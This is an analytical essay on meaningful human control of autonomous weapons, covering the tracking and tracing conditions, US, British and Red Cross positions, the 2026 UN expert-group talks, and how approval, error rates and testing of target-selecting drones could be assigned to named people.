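In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. For a weapon, this gives two conditions:

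- **Tracking:** The system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If those reasons change, so does its behaviour. The system here includes the people and procedures around the weapon.
- **Tracing:** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

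Suppose a pilot launches a homing missile at a radar that is guiding fire at his squadron, and the missile takes 90 seconds to arrive. He attacks because the radar is dangerous, and he is willing to because it stands in an empty field. The missile responds only to the radar's signal and would still fly on if the radar were on the roof of a school, so by itself it tracks very little. But the pilot and the missile together may pass the test, because the pilot checked the field and nobody can move a large radar to a school in 90 seconds.

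Now suppose the missile circles for two hours and attacks the first radar of that type to switch on. The pilot's check may be two hours old and may have been of a different radar. The missile is now an autonomous weapon, even though its seeker is the same, and the system tracks the pilot's reasons much less well.

The missile meets the tracing condition if the pilot knows that its seeker can't recognise a school and that people may blame him for what it hits. A colonel who signs the launch order without reading it doesn't meet the condition, though the pilot still may. Tracing therefore comes close to requiring a responsible individual, but it doesn't require a signature or even someone who could have stopped the strike. An engineer far from the strike could meet the condition if she understands the seeker and accepts that she may have to answer for its effects. A named approver also needs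 the authority to refuse the strike.

Tracking is harder to test because nobody can list every reason a decent pilot might have for holding fire. Engineers can check how a weapon behaves near schools, ambulances and surrendering crews, but they probably wouldn't have thought to test for the panic on a young man's face, which is why Nick Ellison held his fire in Kirkuk.

### Is the phrase too vague?

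The most common criticism of meaningful human control is that nobody knows how to apply it. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy, pointed out that the phrase had spread without an agreed meaning. They also warned against a definition so strict that ordinary weapons would fail it. For example, the crew of a Second World War bomber could not control a bomb after releasing it and often had little idea where it would land.

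Supporters reply that the law of armed conflict already relies on words like these. It requires commanders to avoid "excessive" civilian harm and take "feasible" precautions, and leaves them to judge what that means in each case. Matthew Miller's legal test shows that one can define control fairly precisely by starting from the duties commanders already have. Panama's delegate told the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons that the issue of human control was "not new or vague" after ten years of discussion, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

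The comparison with existing law is fair, but military manuals and a few court judgments have clarified "excessive" over decades, while "meaningful" has received much less clarification. Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped the phrase win wide support, because each government could read its own policy into it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) would accept the alternative wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control" if the text prohibited weapons that inherently lack it.

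An officer can follow a requirement for "meaningful human control" only if it includes limits she can check, such as a maximum of five attacks per drone. She can't tell from the word "meaningful" alone whether 30 seconds per target is enough.

### Does anyone require a name for each strike?

A government could avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring a named person to approve every strike. Neither the United States nor Britain has such a general rule for autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross doesn't ask for one. The elements of a possible international instrument, which the expert group agreed on in September 2026, don't appear to contain one either.

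| Text or position | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials at each of two stages | Whether to develop certain autonomous weapons, and later whether to field them |
| British policy | A senior officer for AI in each major defence organisation | How the organisation manages the risks of AI |
| Red Cross position | The people who use the weapon | Where, when and against what it may attack, so that they can limit its effects |
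| UN elements, September 2026 | People exercising "control and human judgment" | What it takes to keep the weapon's use lawful |

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its best-known sentence requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US explained in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. It added that judgment doesn't require manual control, because people also exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Pryce made all of these decisions before her drone took off, although she made some of them badly.

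The directive is much more specific about who must approve a new type of weapon. Before formal development of certain autonomous weapons begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before a service fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve that too. They have to consider, among other things, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends and, if it can't, whether it will stop or get an operator's input.

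Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, nor do supervised systems such as the guns that protect a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

These senior officials are named approvers of a sort, but they approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, so they can't know whether buses use Pryce's road. If they accepted poor test results, they may share the blame for the strike on the bus, much as an inspector may for the collapse of a bridge he should have closed.

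Horowitz made the same distinction in his interview with Schneider. He said the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate guidance on the use of force, connected to treaty obligations, governs how people take part in a particular decision to attack. In his view, the law requires human responsibility whether a soldier uses a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. He also expects commanders to be careful because their lives may depend on whether their weapons work. That is a good reason to expect them to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but a weaker one when an error would endanger only civilians.

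Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called in July for an update to the directive's 2023 definitions, which suggests that the Pentagon hadn't replaced them by then.

They had already caused some confusion earlier in the year, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Horowitz thought the company was probably right that language models are unsuited to such weapons, but he said the Pentagon wasn't using them that way and hadn't been talking about it. He also complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means.

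Neither side's position would have settled who approves a strike. Anthropic's restriction could keep Claude out of a drone like Pryce's, but the army could install other software and give her the same form to sign. The restriction also wouldn't cover a program that proposes targets to an officer who has half a minute to review each one. The Pentagon's formula, "any lawful purpose", requires a person to approve each strike only if the law does. Under US policy, a commander's decision about the time, place and type of target can count as human judgment over the use of force, so a weapon that selects targets within those limits without further approval could be a lawful use.

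### Britain and the Red Cross

Britain has said since 2022 that it is unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government also says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. It is hard to know exactly what this rules out, because ministers declined to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon after a House of Lords committee urged them to in 2023.

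Under a 2024 policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence, JSP 936, each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it handles the ethical and safety risks of AI. If an organisation buys software with an unmeasured error rate, investigators know one of the people to ask. But the role doesn't include approving individual strikes, and the officer may never hear about most of them.

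In the expert group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the British delegate said that people's direct control over a weapon is only one of several controls that may be necessary to keep its use lawful. Her government doesn't want to put too much weight on one decision, she said, because states that focus on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life might neglect the other controls. She still insisted that people must judge the expected effects of an attack, as the law already requires.

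This makes sense, because Pryce's approval was only as reliable as the test report attached to it. But each person may rely on a check that someone else was supposed to make. For example, the testers might assume that the commander will choose an empty road, while the commander assumes that the drone can recognise a bus. This is another reason to make one officer responsible for the weapon's total error rate.

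The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doesn't ask for approval before every shot either. Its delegate told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would add firm restrictions to make this possible. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people directly, partly because the ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Autonomous weapons could then attack only objects that are military by nature, such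 as tanks, warships and military radars.

The paper uses a bus to explain the last restriction. If an army has borrowed a civilian bus to move troops, the bus may be a lawful target in the morning but carry only civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change in this way, so an approval to strike one is less likely to be out of date two hours later.

If the reports about Bakhmut are true, the ten drones there would have broken the ban, because their task was to destroy everything they recognised, including soldiers. Pryce's mission would probably meet its terms, since she sent her drone to attack armoured vehicles, but the ban would not guard against the drone's mistake in identifying one. That would require a low error rate, an emptier road or a person who checks each target.

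The Red Cross also wanted the United Nations text to restore a reference to the number of engagements, as did Portugal, Ireland and Egypt. Pryce's limit of five attacks is a restriction on the number of engagements.

### What the expert group agreed in September

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group on autonomous weapons met for 30 days over three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. The report sets out elements for an instrument but leaves open whether the instrument should be legally binding.

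Before the group adopted its description of an autonomous weapon, the chair recorded his understanding of it. The description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what it was built for. It excludes attacks on a target, or a specific group of targets, that the people responsible have determined themselves, such as a missile strike on a known radar or an attack on a particular enemy formation. It includes weapons that select targets within a category, such as a drone sent to find armoured vehicles.

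The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair later told states that the elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law applicable in armed conflict, and that they specify how people can exercise that control.

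The order of the words mattered to some governments. Israel argued that "human judgment and control", read as one idea, suggests that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Its delegate said people can also exercise judgment when they design the weapon, plan the mission, set the limits and switch it on. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but were willing to accept the new one.

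Ireland suggested that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The objection is strong for a ship's gun but much weaker for a drone that spends two hours over a road. A rule could require continuing control except where there isn't time for it.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked states whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. Several governments think so. Canada said control could be direct or indirect, and could come before or during an attack. The United Nations transcript of the final day records that, just before the report's adoption, Türkiye said it understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a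 person has already authorised, and not to require constant human control. That reading doesn't bind anyone else, but it fits what Israel and Canada had said. Bangladesh warned against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

The text says less about who is responsible. The chair mentioned only "measures related to responsibility and accountability". The December 2025 draft had stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and had referred to a chain of human command and control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) remarked that such chains are always human, and argued that people can't be meaningfully accountable without meaningful control. Armenia welcomed a responsible chain of command on 3 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so that day's draft still included one. But a chain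 of command runs from a sergeant to a president, and a state could comply with such a clause without recording who in the chain approved a particular strike.

### The missing word

The biggest loss for anyone investigating a strike was traceability, which in these talks means being able to reconstruct what a weapon did and why. The philosophers' tracing, by contrast, concerns a person's understanding. An earlier draft had required states to make a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". That clause was gone by January 2026, and Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored. The July draft again required all four qualities, and the Red Cross urged states to keep them.

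Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text, after changes in the last week of the talks, omitted all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also dropped ethical considerations and references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

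The chair had acknowledged on 3 September that some governments didn't regard certain terms in the draft as agreed or clearly defined in the law of armed conflict. The objection is reasonable for "explainable", because engineers often can't say why a neural network classified a picture as it did. It is less convincing for traceability, which an army can largely achieve by recording the drone's position, its pictures and the software version.

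Without such records, investigators might have Pryce's form and the wreck of a bus but no way to find out whether the drone had left the six kilometres of road she approved. They then wouldn't know whether to start with her or with whoever certified the drone's boundary.

By the chair's account, the remaining requirement is that people can understand the use and expected effects of the weapon in different circumstances. He changed the wording on 3 September because it is hard to guarantee that anyone actually understands. The new wording resembles the tracing condition, which a person can also meet just by being in a position to understand. An officer who could have read the test report but didn't might satisfy both, though she would still deserve blame.

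### Should the rules bind?

Governments that want a treaty say existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it puts duties on states and people but not on machines. Ambassador in den Bosch described this argument to Reuters in a report ThePrint carried in March. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that people can't adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

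The United States and Russia reply that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that each state should decide how people control its weapons. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how the disagreement was already sharp in March, when several states pressed for binding language on human judgment and control.

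Distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to Pryce's drone, as opponents say, so a treaty that merely repeated those duties would add little. But a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new. Fielding such a weapon would violate it, and nobody would have to prove what an officer had in mind when she signed a form. A binding duty to keep records would also help investigators in countries whose armies don't already keep them.

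Even so, a treaty based on the September elements wouldn't necessarily make a named person responsible for each strike. States could bind themselves to "control and human judgment" and still let one officer approve a two-hour mission.

### Two more years

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported.

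The conference reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible, as Anews reports, but states haven't committed to one. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* gives the word as "elaborate".

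Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". The criticism seems justified if the group spends two more years on the same arguments. But the group's task is now the instrument itself, whereas its previous mandate covered only elements of one.

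Published counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that backed moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour of a binding instrument. In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, calls for negotiations.

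None of these numbers is enough under the convention, which decides by consensus, so a single party can still block a protocol in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could take effect sooner and contain stricter rules, but it wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they chose to join.

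## Can approval be given when the weapon picks the target?

An army that already has autonomous weapons has to decide now who approves their use, and at what point, rather than wait until 2028 for the expert group's recommendations. A person could approve each attack, have a chance to veto each one, set limits on a mission before launch, or decide whether the army should field the weapon at all. Armies often combine these options, which differ mainly in what the named approver can know and in what happens if the enemy jams the radio link.

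| Where approval comes | Who would be named | What that person could know | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack | The operator or a local commander | The particular target and who seems to be near it | No approval can arrive, so the weapon must not attack |
| A chance to veto each attack | The supervisor on watch | The same, but only for targets he or she has time to examine | The veto is lost, unless the weapon stops when the link does |
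| Mission limits | The commander who orders the mission | The area, the people in it at launch, and the weapon's tested error rate | The limits still apply, but nobody can change them |
| Fielding | Senior officials | Test results and the kinds of mission the army plans | The approval stands, whether or not anyone tested the weapon without a link |

### Approving each attack, or stopping it

A weapon that waits for a person to approve each target is usually defined as semi-autonomous, so an army that chooses this option gives up the weapon's ability to select targets on its own. In return, the approver is better informed than under any other option. She can see, for example, that a truck has a mortar in it and that a bus has just pulled up nearby, provided she has more than a few seconds to look.

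In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads a group called the American Society for AI, describes the requirement that a human approve each attack as "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine". Approval needs a radio link, time to decide and an operator who is free to pay attention, and he argues that drone crews at the front can't count on any of these. Ukraine's drone commander has described a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front line where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts pilots off from their aircraft.

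"Dead" is too strong, because people are still central to most Ukrainian attacks, and Carey himself mentions drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. He claims that a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions is worse than none, but this depends on how engineers build the weapon. In an earlier edition of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle select no new targets after losing contact. A drone built that way would not attack the bus if the link failed, but the army would lose the attack, and perhaps some soldiers whom the attack would have saved. The requirement can therefore survive jamming, though an army short of soldiers may refuse to accept those losses.

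A veto takes less of the supervisor's time, because he can ignore the attacks that look right. The Patriot's automatic mode already works like this. Its operators can order an "engage hold", which stops the system from automatically attacking a particular target. But the US Army's 2020 air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01*, describes the order mainly as a way to avoid firing at the same target twice. Ukraine's Octopus drones detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, according to the opinion article in The Cipher Brief, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire at once under rules set beforehand.

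How well a supervisor can veto a distant drone's attack depends on what the drone does when it receives no signal. If its link is jammed, a drone designed to attack unless ordered to stop will go ahead without the supervisor being able to intervene, while one that needs renewed approval every few seconds will not attack. Engineers usually choose between these designs long before the mission, so investigators learn little from a supervisor's name on the record unless they also know which design the drone used.

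### Limits that travel with the weapon

Small Wars Journal (2026) gives an example of the third option. A commander permits an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour within a set boundary. She also sets the target characteristics, how confident the software must be before it attacks, and the abort procedures. The system records every action so that others can reconstruct what it did. Major Pryce's form was a simpler version of this.

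Under Carey's more elaborate proposal, commanders would divide the map into cells, classify each one by risk, and limit how much autonomy a drone may use there and for how long. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a high enough certified rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a higher-rated drone could do so; otherwise, a person would have to decide. The drone would carry the map and switch modes as it crossed from one cell to another, without needing a radio. When a cell's time ran out, the drone would drop to its most restrictive mode.

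This deals with jamming, but it relies on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. Carey acknowledges that navigation without satellite signals drifts, and he would refuse to certify a drone for a cell that requires more accuracy than the drone can provide. If the error grew by 20 metres a minute, the drone could be 300 metres from its computed position after 15 minutes, so the commander would have to draw the boundary at least 300 metres further from anyone she wants to protect.

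Classifying the map also takes a lot of work. A sector 20 kilometres wide and 25 deep contains 2,000 cells if each is 500 metres square. At one minute per cell, a commander would need more than 33 hours to classify them once, and people move in that time. Carey expects that software will eventually draft the classifications and a person will review them. The reviewer could then be in the same position as the officer with 120 target proposals an hour, except that one careless approval would cover every attack in the cell. Larger cells would reduce the work, but one cell might then include both an empty field and an inhabited farm. The scheme seems most useful where the situation changes slowly and a few large areas are empty.

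In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study published by the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) proposes a planning checklist that would cover flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. He also considers a ban on attacking wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, which would suit Pryce's road well. He warns against reserving approval for the defence secretary or a regional commander, because local units would then get weapons they need too late or not at all. He suggests that a division or a joint task force might approve weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could approve less controversial ones.

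A battalion commander knows where her soldiers are but is unlikely to have studied the weapon's test data, while an official in the capital is likely to know the data but not where the soldiers are. A good record would therefore name one person who vouches for the weapon's error rate and another who vouches for the place where it is used.

Deveraux relies on a principle from Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, whose proposals were published by the Washington research institute CNAS (2021). Under Work's principle, a person has exercised appropriate judgment if the weapon's use is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. Much the same principle appears in the War on the Rocks article on myths about autonomy and in existing US policy.

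That is reasonable, but Deveraux also wants to redefine the "loop" so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. That definition would not help anyone tell a good approval from a bad one. Pryce and the colonel who signs unread folders would both be "in the loop", and so would whoever released ten drones near Bakhmut.

### When officials refuse to field a weapon

Officials have sometimes used the fourth option to say no, despite its reputation as a formality. In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to an area and searched by radar for an enemy ship. The Navy never fired one at an enemy. The Air Force and the Army later developed LOCAAS, a small munition that would loiter over a battlefield and pick out vehicles. It passed its tests, but by Work's account, which Deveraux quotes, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the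 risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

Officials can reasonably judge that a weapon is too dangerous for any mission its users are likely to give it, but not whether it is safe on a particular road on a particular morning. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can see where a system is reliable and when it is most likely to fail. A commander could use that information to set limits, if she receives it.

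### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews have worked under approval by limits for decades. A commander declares a weapons control status for a particular area and time, and the status determines when crews may fire without asking again. The US Army manual lists three:

- **Weapons hold:** Crews may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- **Weapons tight:** Crews may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules. This is the normal status.
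- **Weapons free:** Crews may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

Under "tight", crews must leave alone an aircraft that nobody can identify, while under "free" they may shoot it down. The named person is the area air defence commander or someone the commander has delegated the decision to. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) notes that this authority can go down to the tactical level. The National Academies list the same three orders for systems that shoot down small drones.

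Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative research group, thinks these orders can govern autonomous weapons with little change. In *Machines Under Command*, an American Mind article republished by The Blaze, he would allow "tight" or "free" against warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, because warships are large and unmistakable and few civilian vessels would be there. In the middle of Tehran he would require "hold", with a person authorising each attack. He calls a control status "a decision with a name and an owner". He argues that the commander who sets it is already responsible for the results when human crews fire, and would be responsible in the same way if machines did.

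He is right that the orders identify someone who can be asked for reasons, and that soldiers already understand such orders. But applying them to weapons that pick their own targets is harder than he suggests.

A weapons control status depends on correct identification of the target. The manual's example reasons for declaring an aircraft hostile include that it seems to be in an attack posture or isn't sending the right friendly code. The British Tornado in 2003 appeared to be diving at a Patriot battery and sent no code. A crew who believed the display could have fired at it under "tight", and also under "hold", because "hold" allows self-defence and they thought they were under attack. An army would also have to decide what self-defence means for a drone with nobody on board, and the simplest answer is to remove the self-defence exception.

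When a human crew applies the phrase "identified as hostile", someone can still doubt the display. An autonomous weapon has to apply it as a number, such as a confidence score of 95 per cent. The commander who orders "weapons tight" may not know who chose that number or how often such scores are wrong.

A "weapons free" order, which allows attacks on everyone not known to be friendly, is hardest to justify on the ground. Friendly aircraft carry transponders and follow planned routes, but a farmer has no way to identify himself to a drone. Under Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so such an order would be unlawful almost anywhere civilians might be. It could be hard to justify even at sea. The Taiwan Strait, for example, is one of the world's busiest shipping routes in peacetime and might not empty quickly if war broke out.

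The manual also has a rule for jamming. An air-defence unit that loses all contact with its headquarters switches to what the Army calls "autonomous operations", meaning that the people in the unit act alone. Their commander takes full responsibility for what the unit fires at, within the existing rules and the last status received. Authority passes to an officer who is there and can judge the situation. A drone has no such officer, so when its link fails, authority stays with whoever set its limits. That person has to decide before launch what a local commander would normally decide on the spot.

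### What the commander would be initialling

Captain Okafor's initials covered the danger from a bomb that explodes where the bomber's crew aims it. Suppose her controller has no bomber that morning, only an autonomous drone that will search the ground around the stone hut for the machine-gun crew. The drone may attack the gun crew and injure a soldier in her platoon with fragments, or it may pick the soldier's own group as its target.

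Let r be the risk to him if the drone picks the right target, q the chance that it picks his group, and h the risk to him if it does. His total risk is:

(1 − q)r + qh

With invented values of r = 0.1 per cent (the danger-close threshold), q = 2 per cent and h = 40 per cent, this comes to 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.00898, or about 0.9 per cent. That is about nine times the threshold, and nearly nine tenths of the risk comes from the possibility of a wrong target. If Okafor sends ten such drones and their errors are independent, the soldier's risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00898)¹⁰, or about 8.6 per cent.

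Ten drones with the same software probably wouldn't make independent errors. If all ten make the same choice, the soldier's risk falls to about 3 per cent, because on most days none of them picks his group. But on the one day in fifty when they all pick it, they would hit almost everyone in the group. Okafor might reasonably fear that more than the higher average risk, and she couldn't tell from a single percentage on a form which of the two she was accepting.

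Moving the soldiers back, the usual remedy for danger close, also stops working. When the controller asked whether the platoon could move back 50 metres, he was trying to reduce r, but this does not reduce q if the drone can still find the soldiers at their new position. Even if r were zero, the total would pass 0.1 per cent once q exceeded 0.25 per cent, since 0.0025 × 0.4 = 0.001. For an autonomous weapon, the distance that matters most is from the soldiers to the edge of the area the weapon may search, with an allowance for drift.

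Okafor could still approve the strike. If the enemy is about to overrun her platoon and each soldier has a one in five chance of being killed, a 9 per cent risk from ten drones may be the better choice. Deveraux similarly argues that defending a position in danger of falling calls for less certainty about targets than a planned strike where there may be civilians. But Okafor can weigh those risks only if someone has given her a reasonable estimate of q. She had a handbook for the bomb, but she would need trials to estimate q for the drone.

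### Why 1,200 good trials may not be enough

Testers could send the drone over ground containing both an enemy gun crew and a friendly squad, and record which it picks. If it made no mistakes in about 1,200 trials, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that q is below 0.25 per cent (0.9975¹²⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent), by the same arithmetic as for Pryce's surrender trials. If it made one mistake, they would need about 1,900 trials in all to reach the same conclusion.

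That limit assumes r is zero. If r is 0.05 per cent, q has to stay below about 0.125 per cent to keep the total under the threshold, and showing this takes about 2,400 trials without a mistake. The trials must also match the mission. To the drone, a squad lying in dry grass at noon may look quite different from one crouching in smoke, and a drone that never attacks soldiers standing still might attack soldiers who are running.

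The enemy will try to prevent the conditions from matching. The US Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual on defending against drones, teaches soldiers to disguise a missile launcher as a cargo truck and to make decoys slightly more conspicuous than real equipment. Any competent enemy does the same. A decoy machine gun 30 metres from Okafor's platoon could draw the drone there. This would greatly increase r, because the drone would be attacking something it had misidentified as the right target. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the causes of failure.

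A clever enemy can make an ordinary bomb less effective but cannot change its blast radius, whereas it can change the value of q. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the Lantos Commission in September that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs. Even 1,200 trials on a range where no one is trying to fool the weapon are therefore weak evidence of what q will be when an enemy is looking for the one change that works.

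Software updates can cause a related problem by making earlier trial results out of date. Suppose the drone recognises friendly soldiers by an infrared patch on their helmets and never attacks anyone wearing one in 1,200 trials. The enemy captures some patches and sews them onto its own helmets, so the drone starts ignoring enemy soldiers. Engineers respond with an update that gives the patch less weight. The drone now attacks the enemy again, but Okafor's soldiers have lost the protection measured in the trials, and her form may still list the old result.

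Repeating every trial after a monthly update would take 40 trials a day. Engineers should also run recorded pictures from old trials through the new version, because this catches many mistakes in an afternoon, but it won't show where the new version would have flown or what it would have seen there. If the weapon keeps learning during missions, there is no fixed version to test. Areej argues in Homeland Security Newswire that certification may then mean less the longer the weapon is in use, and that an enemy could feed it misleading data.

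Deveraux assumes that the first US weapons of this kind will stay far from friendly forces and civilians. This is the safest response to the uncertainty about q, because a drone can't target a platoon that is out of its reach. But weapons kept that far away would be of little help to a unit in Okafor's position.

### A missile salvo, a trench and a street

Suppose eight missiles appear over the horizon 27 kilometres from a warship, flying at about the speed of sound. They will arrive in about 80 seconds. An officer who approved each interception would have ten seconds per missile, less the time the ship's own weapons need to reach them. The crew can veto an interception because they are on board and no jammer can cut them off from their weapons, but they will seldom have good grounds to do so. The approval that counts is the captain's decision about when to switch on automatic fire, in which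 direction and against what. According to the Lieber Institute article, commanders on ships with the American Aegis defence system already choose among prepared programs with different levels of autonomy instead of approving each interception.

A captain who lets a ship's weapon pick its targets knows that the ship is under attack and where friendly aircraft should be, so he should be named as accountable for its strikes. Requiring him to approve every shot would not guarantee a better result. In 1988 the captain of the American cruiser Vincennes personally authorised an attack on an airliner that his crew had mistaken for an Iranian fighter, killing all 290 people aboard.

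Attacking ships is a harder case than stopping missiles because the weapon could hit a civilian vessel, such as a ferry. A weapon that searches for ships beyond radio range depends on limits that someone set hours earlier and on accurate knowledge of who else is at sea.

Suppose an army company has to take a trench at dawn. Jamming has cut off every radio-controlled drone for a week and there are no fibre-optic ones, so nobody can approve or veto individual attacks. Officials in the capital know nothing about this trench. The commander could still release ten autonomous drones over 400 metres of it for fifteen minutes. He knows the last civilians left a year ago. His own soldiers are 800 metres back and won't move until the fifteen minutes are over, so q is low as long as the drones stay inside the boundary.

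Supporters would compare this to artillery. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, which Deveraux quotes, the US argued that an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be like other weapons that armies use against an area. The comparison is fair for a few minutes, but an observer who sees a white flag can stop the guns, and nobody could recall these drones. The drones could also follow a man who has left the trench to surrender, which a shell can't do.

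Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy on the reported test near Bakhmut: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A commander who approves an area for such an attack also approves the deaths of any medics, wounded men and surrendering soldiers in it. He could reduce the problem by limiting the drones' targets to mortars and vehicles, as the Red Cross would require, though a trench may contain few of either.

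Ramos believes that a person must make the decision in street fighting. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and someone at a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. He argues that soldiers judge this from context and behaviour, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Because "AI computes; it does not judge," he thinks more data won't fix the problem.

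His own story fits this poorly, since he was there with experienced soldiers and still approved fire at the wrong place. He acknowledges that software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Nobody has measured whether soldiers or machines make more mistakes in such streets, so his claim that machines can't replace human judgment there is a prediction.

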